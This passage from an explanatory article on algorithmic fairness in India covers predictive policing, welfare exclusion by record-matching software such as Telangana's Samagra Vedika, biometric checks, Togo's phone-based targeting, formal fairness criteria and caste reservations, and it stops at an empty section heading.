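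Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have equal crime, but past patrols have left 60 records in A and 40 in B. Ten patrols go out each month, and each records five offences wherever it goes. If police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to A and add 30 records, while four go to B and add 20. A's share stays at 60% however long this continues, and police cannot tell from the records that the areas have equal crime. If police instead send all ten patrols to whichever area has more records, A's share rises to 73% after one month and 80% after two.

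The feedback loop in predictive policing weakens if the model learns from crimes that victims report, because those reports don't depend on where patrols go. The loop doesn't disappear, though, because people who fear the police report fewer crimes.

Unequal arrest rates in India are documented, but a feedback loop driven by software is only a plausible risk. Context quotes Nikita Sonavane of the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, who expects any new predictive system to continue the unjust criminalisation of marginalised communities, but the article does not measure this effect in any system. It also describes arrests after communal clashes in Delhi, in which police used facial recognition and most of those charged were Muslim. We cannot tell how much the software contributed to that proportion without knowing who took part in the clashes.

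### Are people any better?

Human lenders, recruiters and officers also discriminate, so removing a biased model might return the decision to a more biased person. Existing studies don't establish whether models or people are more biased. In Zaveri and Shah's first test, GPT-4 picked 48% of the candidates with other surnames and 13.5% of those with SC or ST surnames, a ratio of 0.28. The ratio for human recruiters in 2007 was about 0.67. By that comparison GPT-4 was far more biased than the recruiters, but its ratio was 0.85 after it had seen three past hires, and the models that Roy and colleagues tested showed no significant difference. The studies also used different jobs, surnames and decisions, and they are almost two decades apart.

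A fair comparison would give the same applications, with surnames assigned at random, to recruiters alone, a model alone, and recruiters who see the model's recommendation. The last group matters because biased recommendations can change reviewers' decisions, as they did in an experiment that Roy and colleagues cite. The comparison should also vary schools and addresses, since a test that changes only the surname cannot detect other proxies. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats and planting a known disparity to confirm that the test can find one.

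Lending requires a different design, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its officers or its model would refuse, then compare repayment by caste. For policing, researchers could survey households about crimes they suffered and check whether officers or the software sent patrols closer to where those crimes occurred.

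A model that is no more biased than the average recruiter can do more harm if many employers use it. Suppose each of five recruiters has an independent 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified Dalit applicant. The chance that all five reject the applicant is about 3%. If all five employers instead use one model with the same 50% error rate, and it gives the same answer each time, that chance rises to 50%.

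## Income, missing records and wrongful exclusion from welfare

India gives free grain to about 800 million people, and its officials increasingly use software to check who qualifies. An exclusion error occurs when an eligible household is refused, and an inclusion error when an ineligible household receives the benefit. Anti-fraud drives aim to reduce inclusion errors, which cost the government money, but they usually create exclusion errors too.

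Suppose 1 million households hold ration cards and 130,000 of them are ineligible. A state compares the cards with its vehicle records and cancels the card of anyone who appears to own a car. If it requires a close match between records, it catches 60% of the ineligible households and wrongly flags 2% of the eligible ones. If it accepts looser matches, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%. The percentages are invented.

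| | Before the drive | Close match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible households with a card | 130,000 | 52,000 | 13,000 |
| Eligible households that lose their card | 0 | 17,400 | 87,000 |
| Cards cancelled | 0 | 95,400 | 204,000 |
| Share of cancellations that are wrong | – | 18% | 43% |

Accepting looser matches removes another 39,000 ineligible households and another 69,600 eligible ones. The state saves money on both, so it has no financial reason to prefer the close match. It could avoid most of the wrongful cancellations by visiting flagged homes before it cancels anything.

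Inclusion errors are also easier to count than exclusion errors. Nagaland Post's *Survey finds ineligible beneficiaries in PMGKAY* (2026) reports that an official evaluation of the free-grain scheme found an inclusion error of 13.2% nationally and nearly 40% in West Bengal, Tripura and Tamil Nadu. The evaluation sampled 51,303 households that were already beneficiaries, so it could not measure how many eligible households receive nothing.

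Many people are excluded from welfare for reasons unrelated to software. India's food law promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of the population, which would now be roughly 930 million people. But the government still calculates the limit from the 2011 census, and PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* puts that limit at 813.5 million. Using the old census therefore leaves out nearly 120 million people before anyone checks their records.

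### How a rickshaw puller became a car owner

The best-documented case of wrongful exclusion by software comes from Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents. Posidex Technologies built the software, Samagra Vedika, for the Hyderabad police in 2016. The state tried it in the food scheme that year and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each person, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera.

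The databases often spell the same person's name differently, such as "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna", so software that required identical spellings would miss many true matches. Samagra Vedika uses a technique called entity resolution instead. Amnesty International (2024) could not obtain the system's code, but described how the technique generally works:

1. The software cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly belong to different people.
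2. It compares the remaining pairs and scores how likely each is to be one person. Samagra Vedika appears to use name and address, along with date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as matches and groups them into one profile.

A lower matching threshold finds more of the true matches but also links more records that belong to different people. Under the state's eligibility rules, a family cannot hold a food card if, for example, it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a member has a regular job. If the software finds a close enough match in the vehicle records, it tags the family as ineligible, so a false match leads to a refusal.

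This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in her sixties who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives in a Hyderabad slum. The state cancelled her card in 2016 and took four years to consider her renewal application. It rejected the application in 2021 because the software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her trace the car's real owner. Officials accepted that the software was wrong but then refused her because, they said, her family earned too much. Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue.

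Officials were allowed to overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often accepted its output even after applicants had proved their case.

False matches could also affect some communities more than others. A shared name is weak evidence of identity if thousands of people have it, so a system that gives too much weight to names will make more mistakes in communities where a few names are very common. Addresses help less in a slum where many homes have no number. Both victims named in the investigation are Muslim women in Hyderabad, but the activist who found such cases works in that city, so we can't infer from them which groups the software misidentifies most often.

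An audit could have tested this with invented records. Amnesty International spent a year preparing one that would have used the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, but the software cost too much.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Most of the cancellations came before the Samagra Vedika software, although news reports often attribute all of them to it. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* cites a government affidavit that puts the 2014 cancellations alone at 1.171 million, so the software can account for at most about 690,000 of the total.

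S Q Masood, a social activist, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case because the COVID-19 lockdown had ended. The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards* reports that, on appeal, Justice Gavai compared the process to a computer deciding whose card was bogus and asked why cardholders had received no notice.

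In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state on 27 April 2022 to check in the field all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives issued in 2016. The state also had to consider cardholders' objections without undue delay and explain what field checks, if any, it had made before cancelling the cards.

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. Pulitzer Center concludes that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, and contrasts this with the government's statement that the software links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases.

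The two figures do not necessarily conflict. The government's figure appears to be a share of all cases checked, while 7.5% is a share of the refusals that officials reviewed. In the example above, close matching wrongly flags only 2% of eligible households, but 18% of the cancellations are wrong.

The 7.5% could be too high an estimate for all the cancelled cards, because people who knew they were eligible had the most reason to apply and some families may have become poorer since losing their cards. But officials who had trusted the software once may have trusted it again, which would make the estimate too low. The count of 15,471 is more useful as a minimum number of families whom the state itself accepted as eligible, with 286,165 applications still to be processed.

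Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official for information technology in Telangana, told the investigators that in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt. He said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found "very high levels of accuracy". Neither the state nor Posidex has published data that would let anyone verify this accuracy.

South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that Telangana was still using the software to assess new applications in January 2024, when Bismillah Bee had not yet received her card. In July 2025 the state began distributing over 560,000 new cards, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025).

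### Haryana's family ID and the national drive

Haryana, in northern India, gives each family an identity number and uses the linked records to decide who receives benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, the second part of the same investigation found that this system had declared several thousand living people dead. The state stopped their old-age and widows' pensions, and they had to prove they were alive. In 2023 Haryana's chief minister told the state assembly that the family database had led officials to stop 63,353 old-age pensions, and that 44,050 of the recipients, about 70%, were in fact eligible.

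ETV Bharat reports that Haryana deleted 1.343 million ration cards in 2025. The state has about 2% of India's people but accounted for almost a third of the 4.141 million cards deleted nationally. The figure doesn't show how many deletions were wrong, but such a large share deserves an independent check.

The central government runs a similar nationwide exercise called Rightful Targeting. It compares beneficiaries with tax, vehicle, company and other records, and sends suspicious cases to the states. Kashmir Life's *Over 43,000 Ineligible Ration Card Beneficiaries Removed in Jammu Kashmir, Parliament Informed* reports that by July 2026 the exercise had flagged 59.6 million cases and the states had removed 23.5 million people. The number flagged is uncertain, since News Arena's *Govt may issue nearly 3 crore more ration cards* (2026) reports that a minister had put it at 85.1 million a month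 earlier. Neither figure shows how many people the states cleared after a visit and how many they had yet to check.

Some of the rules for flagging beneficiaries are simple. The Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit* lists unused cards, duplicates, beneficiaries over 100 and children who are the only person on a card. A mistyped year of birth could trigger the age rule, and an orphan could trigger the rule about children.

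The government says it has received no complaints of wrongly deleted ration cards, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. This is weak evidence that the deletions were correct, because people who receive no notice or reason may not know they can complain, or to whom.

A better argument for the drive is that the scheme has a fixed number of places, so removing an ineligible person makes room for an eligible one. This reduces exclusion only if states fill the places, and PRS Legislative Research reports that about 7.9 million were vacant in July 2026.

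### Fingerprints and faces

Even people with a valid card may have to prove their identity each time they collect food. At most ration shops, a customer puts a finger on a scanner, which compares the print with the one stored under their Aadhaar number. Manual work wears fingerprints down, so the check is more likely to fail for labourers than for office workers. According to PRS Legislative Research, a parliamentary committee reported in July 2026 that authentication failures were a recurring problem among manual labourers and elderly people. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes Aadhaar-linked exclusions from pensions, public work and payments to farmers, as well as from food rations.

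The government replies that shops can also accept an iris scan, a code sent to the customer's phone, or authentication by another family member. Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Sees 1.5 Lakh Ration Cards Deleted Over Five Years* reports that the government has also advised states not to refuse food to genuine beneficiaries because of a technical failure. The alternatives do not help everyone. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* notes that elderly people's irises can also stop matching their records, and a code is useless to someone without a phone.

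The government can also cite the 98.75% of grain distributed through digital authentication as evidence of successful use, but this percentage counts only grain that people received. It does not fall when someone fails the check and goes home with nothing.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Jharkhand, in eastern India, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a food scheme with about 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring biometric checks did not by itself reduce theft from the scheme. The requirement hardly changed the average household's benefits, but it cut benefits by 10% for households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number.

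The same researchers had earlier found better results in Andhra Pradesh, which then included Telangana. Biometric smartcards for pensions and public-work wages made payments faster and reduced theft without reducing access. One likely reason is that officials could still pay people who had no card.

In July 2025 the central government made face matching compulsory for take-home food rations, which go mainly to young children, pregnant women and new mothers. By June 2026, 932,322 of the 43.7 million eligible beneficiaries, or 2.13%, had not completed the identity check and face match, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The completion rate for both steps was 99.94% in Karnataka, but 75% in Arunachal Pradesh, 79% in Sikkim and 89% in Nagaland.

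Those three low-scoring states are all in the north-east. The software may recognise faces from that region less reliably, but poor connections and remote villages could produce the same pattern. The ministry could distinguish between these explanations by publishing figures that count failed attempts separately from people nobody has yet tried to match. It has also not told parliament how many unmatched people went without food.

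### Does it matter whether the system learns?

Only some of these systems learn from data in the sense described at the start. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes Samagra Vedika as AI verification but Haryana's system as a family-ID database.

| System | What it does | Does it learn from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Samagra Vedika | Links records, then applies eligibility rules | Yes, to link the records |
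| Haryana's family ID | Combines records about each family | Unclear |
| Rightful Targeting | Compares records and applies fixed rules | Apparently not |
| Fingerprint check | Compares a print with a stored one | Partly |
| Face match | Compares a face with a stored photograph | Yes |

A widow loses the same pension whether a clerk's typing error marks her as dead or a trained model confuses her with a dead neighbour. Either way, she needs notice, a reason and an official who can restore the payment.

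Whoever has to fix the system needs to know whether a wrongful exclusion came from a false record, a fixed rule or a trained matching system. A clerk can correct a false death record at its source, and anyone can read a fixed rule and think of people it would wrongly catch. A trained matching system needs testing on real cases from each community, because its errors may follow patterns that nobody intended. Correcting one family's profile does not change the threshold that produced the error.

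### Togo's phone-based payments

Machine learning can also help governments find poor people they would otherwise miss. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no full register of household incomes. Emily Aiken and colleagues surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards, then trained a model to predict poverty from patterns in calls, texts and other phone use. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used the model's predictions to choose recipients in the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts).

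In 2022 the researchers reported that the phone model produced 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government had considered. These reductions are relative, so if targeting by area missed 60 of every 100 eligible people, the phone model would miss between 47 and 58. The model would have made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods based on a complete household register, which Togo did not have.

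Errors also had different consequences in Togo and Telangana. Togo used predictions to give out new money, so a person the model missed was no poorer than before, whereas an error in Telangana's matching could take away food that a family already relied on.

The model could not score people without phones. A survey in 2018 and 2019 found that about 65% of individuals in Togo owned a mobile phone, and about 85% of households had at least one. If 15% of poor households have no phone, even a perfect model will miss 15% of them. Comparisons of accuracy among phone users leave out these households, so a government that uses this method also needs a way to register people in person. Shared phones also make it harder to tell whose activity the records show, as they do in India.

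Later studies suggest that phone data is a cheap way to identify poor households, but not the most accurate. In Afghanistan, Aiken and other colleagues found that, among households with phones, it identified the extremely poor nearly as well as surveys of consumption or wealth, and that combining the sources worked best. In Bangladesh, researchers compared three ways of choosing about 22,000 poor households from 106,000. A survey of household characteristics was the most accurate, but the phone model cost much less. A randomised trial of Togo's payments found that the cash improved food security and mental health, but it did not test how recipients were chosen.

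### Recognising objects in poorer homes

Income can affect a system's accuracy even when the system doesn't allocate benefits. Accuracy gaps between income groups were small in Indian speech recognition, but they have been larger in software that identifies objects in photographs. The standard test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world, labeled with each family's monthly income.

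In 2019 DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested six object-recognition systems on 117 types of item. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for items in homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those in homes with incomes above $3,500. For example, the systems labelled bars of soap in a Nepali home as food. The researchers suggested that the gap arose because most training photographs came from richer countries and because developers had found many of them through English search terms.

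The test itself may account for part of the gap. Dollar Street often labels an item by its purpose, and poorer families may use a general-purpose object where richer ones have a specialised product. For example, a system that labels a cooking fire "fire" instead of "stove" is marked wrong, even though it has described the photograph correctly.

In 2023 Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and a similar collection. The newer models were more accurate overall, but the accuracy gap between world regions was more than three times as large in the best models as in the weakest. Developers often keep only images with English captions for training, and in 2024 Pouget and colleagues found that this filtering lowered accuracy on photographs from poorer homes. Training first on captions in all languages and then on English ones recovered much of the loss while keeping performance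 on standard English tests. The models in these studies are older than the leading systems of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

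## Competing definitions of fairness

A lender that wants to treat two castes fairly could approve the same share of applicants from each, make each kind of mistake equally often for both, or ensure that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both. When the castes repay at different rates, no lender can fully achieve all three. Even perfect prediction would achieve only the last two, because approval rates would still differ.

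### Four criteria

In the formulas below, A and B are two groups, and P(X | Y) is the share of people in situation Y for whom X is true.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Under demographic parity, a lender that approves 60% of General applicants must also approve 60% of Scheduled Caste (SC) applicants. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out two weaknesses in this rule. A lender could choose General borrowers carefully and SC borrowers carelessly and still satisfy it. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, a lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would violate it.

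They proposed two criteria that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

For a scholarship, the condition might be that the student would finish the degree. If 90% of the General students who would finish receive an award, then 90% of the SC students who would finish must also receive one.

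Equalised odds keeps that condition and adds one for people who would not repay:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

A lender that mistakenly approves 30% of future defaulters in one group must then approve 30% of them in the other.

Calibration applies to scores. It requires that a given score imply the same chance of repayment in each group:

P(repays | score s, A) = P(repays | score s, B), for every score s

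If 70% of General borrowers with a score of 700 repay, then 70% of SC borrowers with that score should also repay. A stricter version of this requirement is that the score itself must equal the probability of repayment.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, American software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because equally reliable ratings make some imbalance in errors unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data,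 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The same arithmetic applies to a lender that refuses everyone it expects to default. For each group, let:

- p be the base rate, here the share of applicants who would default
- FNR (false negative rate) be the share of future defaulters the lender approves
- PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted
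- FPR (false positive rate) be the share of good borrowers the lender refuses.

Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the lender refuses pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrongful ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of good borrowers refused, and dividing that by all the good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

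If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates of default, their false positive rates must differ, unless the lender never refuses anyone who would repay or never refuses anyone who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Future defaulters refused | 280 | 140 |
| Good borrowers refused | 70 | 35 |
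| Refusals that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Future defaulters approved (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Good borrowers refused (FPR) | 11.7% | 4.4% |

The lender refuses good borrowers from group A 2.7 times as often as those from group B. It could achieve equalised odds by refusing 11.7% of good borrowers in each group, but then only 60% of its refusals in group B would be correct.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about scores. A score can meet three conditions together only when the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration in the strict sense, equal average scores across groups for people who would default, and equal average scores across groups for people who would not.

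The proof is short. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y that of people who would default, with the same x and y in both groups. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. For base rates of 40% and 20%, this gives:

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every good borrower gets a score of zero and every defaulter a score of one. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical. Giving everyone the same score then meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for choosing between applicants.

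Meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so accepting approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign. But it does not rule out meeting either calibration or equalised odds on its own. It applies to outcomes as recorded, so if biased records exaggerate the difference in base rates, better records would reduce the conflict between the two.

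### Which criterion suits which use

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that no fairness metric is perfect, so developers must choose which ethical trade-offs to accept in each context.

Transcription and translation are among the easiest. Speakers all want a correct result, and a better transcript for a Maithili speaker takes nothing away from a Hindi speaker. Equal accuracy is therefore enough, which *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) defines as:

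P(error | A) = P(error | B)

For speech recognition, the word error rate replaces this probability. The developer should close the gap by improving the Maithili transcripts, because making the Hindi transcripts worse would also satisfy the formula.

Equal accuracy across groups does not ensure fairness when people compete for a scarce good, because it does not measure who gains from the errors. Suppose 100 General and 100 SC students apply for a scholarship, and 50 in each group meet the standard. A model gives awards to all 50 qualified General students and ten unqualified ones, but to only 40 of the qualified SC students. It is 90% accurate for both groups, but its errors give General students ten extra awards and deny SC students ten that they qualified for. Even perfect accuracy would not determine who should get the awards if there were only 60 for the 100 qualified students.

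For loans, equal opportunity addresses the most obvious allocative harm, which is refusing people who would repay. Measuring it requires reliable repayment records, which lenders lack for the people they refuse. Calibration matters most when an official reads the score. If a risk score of 30% corresponded to an actual risk of 20% for one caste and 40% for another, the official would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. According to Chouldechova, statistical parity suits admissions and hiring because a law or policy may call for proportional selection.

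Passing any of these tests is weak evidence of fairness. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score used a marker of group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's occupation, while in the other it used only wealth, which directly affected repayment. No test based on scores, groups and outcomes alone can tell these cases apart, so Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criteria to find problems to investigate.

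### Reservations as a model of fairness

Under India's constitution, fairness may take account of groups. As *AMBEDKAR* (2025) summarises it, Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and Article 15 bars the state from discriminating solely on grounds such as caste, sex or religion. But Article 15 also permits special provisions for disadvantaged classes, and Article 16 lets the state reserve public jobs for those not adequately represented.

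The Supreme Court of India's early judgments treated reservations as an exception to equality. In *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), the court described how its view had changed since the 1970s. It now regards reservations as part of equality, reasoning that treating people alike whatever their circumstances does not make them equal in fact.

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) calls affirmative action in India and the United States the largest practical use of statistical parity, but the match is loose. India reserves 15% of places for Scheduled Castes (SC), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for economically weaker sections, according to *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026). These quotas set shares of places, while statistical parity compares success rates among applicants. The reserved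 share is also closer to a minimum than a target. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, explain that institutions must first fill the open places with the highest scorers of any caste. If SC candidates win three of the open places at an institution with 100 places overall, and other SC candidates fill the 15 reserved places, the SC total is 18.

The case for applying this idea to algorithms runs roughly as follows:

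1. Indian equality law looks at people's real circumstances and allows different treatment to offset a disadvantage.
2. A selection test that rewards skills available mainly to privileged classes excludes others from the start.
3. A model trained on the results of unequal schooling, pay or credit can exclude people in the same way.
4. Adjusting the model's output by caste offsets that disadvantage, much as lower qualifying marks do in an examination.

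*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* goes further and argues that, because of reservations, Indian law probably requires group parity for caste and sex. That seems too strong as a general rule. The state's power to reserve jobs and university places does not show that a private lender must, or even may, equalise approval rates across groups. The argument is strongest for public selection, where reservations already apply.

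### Three objections

The oldest objection is that selection should reward individual merit. In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that reservations imply choosing a less meritorious person, but denied that they were "anti-merit". It also listed posts, such as airline pilot, for which merit alone should count. The court has since moved towards a broader idea of merit, and in 2022 it said that performance in an open examination was too narrow a definition, according to The Wire's *Why the Supreme Court Said Reservation Is Not at Odds With Merit*. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* cites a study by Deshpande and Weisskopf that found no evidence that affirmative action reduced efficiency in India.

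The effect of a lower cut-off for Scheduled Caste (SC) students depends on whether the same marks predict the same later performance in both groups. If SC students later do better than General-category students with the same marks, the marks understate their ability, and a lower cut-off would select on merit more accurately. If both groups do equally well at the same marks, a lower cut-off gives up some predicted performance in exchange for representation. Universities could check which is the case with their own records.

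Another objection is that advantage varies within a category. A lower cut-off for all SC applicants first helps those just below the old one, who may be the better-off members of the group. For OBC reservations, the courts exclude affluent families, known as the "creamy layer". The New Indian Express' *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (2026) describes a November ruling on how parents' pay counts when deciding who is excluded. In August the government argued that the exclusion does not apply to Scheduled Castes and Tribes, according to The Pioneer's *Creamy layer principle not applicable to quotas for SCs, STs* (2026). But the 2024 *Davinder Singh* judgment let states divide the Scheduled Castes into subgroups when allocating reservations. An algorithm could make similar distinctions, but this would require collecting more sensitive data.

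The remaining objection is to fixing groups in code. A column with four values does not capture the relationships between people that Singh and colleagues emphasise, and it can remain in use after the reason for it no longer applies. Indian law has a useful test for this, which requires a classification to have an understandable basis and a rational connection to its purpose. Developers could record both for every group adjustment and review them on a set date. This would not capture caste as a relationship, but it would prevent an adjustment from remaining in use only because nobody had reviewed it.

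### Different cut-offs for different groups

The simplest group-aware correction leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off score for each group. To achieve equal opportunity, a lender calculates what share of each group's good borrowers would pass at every possible cut-off. It then chooses the most profitable combination of cut-offs that passes the same share of good borrowers in every group.

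Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing four racial groups. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of avoiding default.

| Rule | What is equal between groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | Nothing | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | The cut-off | 99.3% |
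| Equal opportunity | Share of good borrowers approved | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Shares of good borrowers and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants approved | 69.8% |

When all groups had the same score cut-off, Black applicants who would repay had a much harder time qualifying than their white or Asian counterparts. Under statistical parity, they had an easier time. Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default most accurately for white applicants, and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It also required two cut-offs per group and a lottery for applicants who scored between them.

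These percentages are more useful for ranking the criteria than for estimating what fairness costs. The researchers counted a person as defaulting if they defaulted on any of their accounts, partly because this made the differences between the criteria easier to see. At the cut-off where 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, only about 2% would default on a given new loan.

Equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from borrowers to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. However, more people from disadvantaged groups who will later default get loans, and a default may leave them worse off than a refusal. The lender also has to know each applicant's group, and applicants with identical scores can get different decisions. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that group-specific cut-offs are practically the same as affirmative action and that there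 is a significant likelihood American courts would reject them. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) discusses an adjustable setting between treating individuals alike and equalising groups. It argues that public debate should guide the choice of setting and that people should review the re-ranked decisions.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group can also widen one gap while closing another. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), giving COMPAS ratings the same predictive value for men and women required cut-offs of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. Among people who did not reoffend, those cut-offs would wrongly flag 39% of men and 9% of women.

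India has set group cut-offs badly before. In 2008 the Supreme Court said that the OBC cut-off in central universities should be 10% below the open one. Jawaharlal Nehru University calculated this from the score of the last person admitted to an open place, so nobody could know the OBC cut-off in advance. Aygün and Turhan show how unstable such a rule is. Suppose a university has one open place and two OBC places, and the OBC cut-off is ten points below the open one. A General applicant scores 90, and two OBC applicants score 85 and 84. All three get in, because the OBC cut-off is 80. If another General applicant scores 100 and takes the open place, the OBC cut-off rises to 90 and both OBC places fall vacant. If the university opens the vacant places to everyone, they go to the applicants with 90 and 85, and the one with 84 is rejected.

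In 2011 the court called the university's method "arbitrary and discriminatory" and required minimum marks to be announced in advance. It also required universities to open OBC places to everyone once they run out of eligible OBC candidates. Aygün and Turhan prove that, among the rules they consider for doing this, filling those places last gives the highest-scoring intake. A lender or employer that recalculates its cut-offs from each batch of applicants could repeat the university's mistake.

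### Fair by caste and by gender, unfair to Dalit women

All the criteria above compare groups that somebody has chosen. Suppose 1,900 people apply for a loan and every one of them would repay. A lender's hypothetical results are:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 840 of 1,400 (60%) |
| Dalit | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
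| Both | 840 of 1,400 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1,140 of 1,900 (60%) |

The lender meets statistical parity and equal opportunity when applicants are compared by caste alone or by gender alone, but it approves only 30% of Dalit women. High approval rates for Dalit men offset this in the caste comparison, and high rates for General women offset it in the gender comparison.

The term "intersectional unfairness" draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on Black women whose experience neither race nor gender alone explained. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts the best-known measurement of it, by Buolamwini and Gebru in 2018. Commercial facial recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, with a gap in error rates of up to 34 percentage points.

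India's quotas, known as reservations, face a version of the same problem. "Vertical" reservations are for caste and economic categories, while "horizontal" ones, such as those for women or disabled people, cut across these categories. A women's quota applied separately within the places reserved for Scheduled Castes would guarantee some to women from those castes, whereas separate totals for women and for Scheduled Castes would not. According to *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*, the law does not specify whether someone who qualifies for several horizontal quotas counts towards all of them or only one. Tamil Nadu avoids some of this ambiguity by nesting its groups, with places for poor widows inside the women's quota.

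A developer could set a separate cut-off for Dalit women, but the number of possible groups grows quickly as more attributes are combined. Four caste categories, two genders, 22 scheduled languages and urban or rural residence produce 352 combinations, many of them too small to test reliably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats the choice of which combinations to test as a governance decision that requires knowledge of the field. For a rural lender in Bihar, Dalit women would be an obvious group to test first.

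## Measuring bias when group membership is not recorded

A lender that has never recorded caste cannot tell whether it refuses Dalits more often than other applicants. If it starts recording caste, it can calculate the gap in refusal rates, but its loan officers, and anyone who steals the file, can then look up each applicant's caste. Leaving caste out gives applicants little protection, because a model can infer it from proxies, and it prevents auditors from checking whether the model does so.

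India's new census raises the same problem on a national scale. Kumar (2026), in *Caste returns to census after 1931*, reports that the form includes questions on each person's caste, Aadhaar number, passport number and number of bank accounts. Chandramouli (2026), in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census*, argues for stronger legal rules on who collects caste data and how they use it.

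### What official caste data exists

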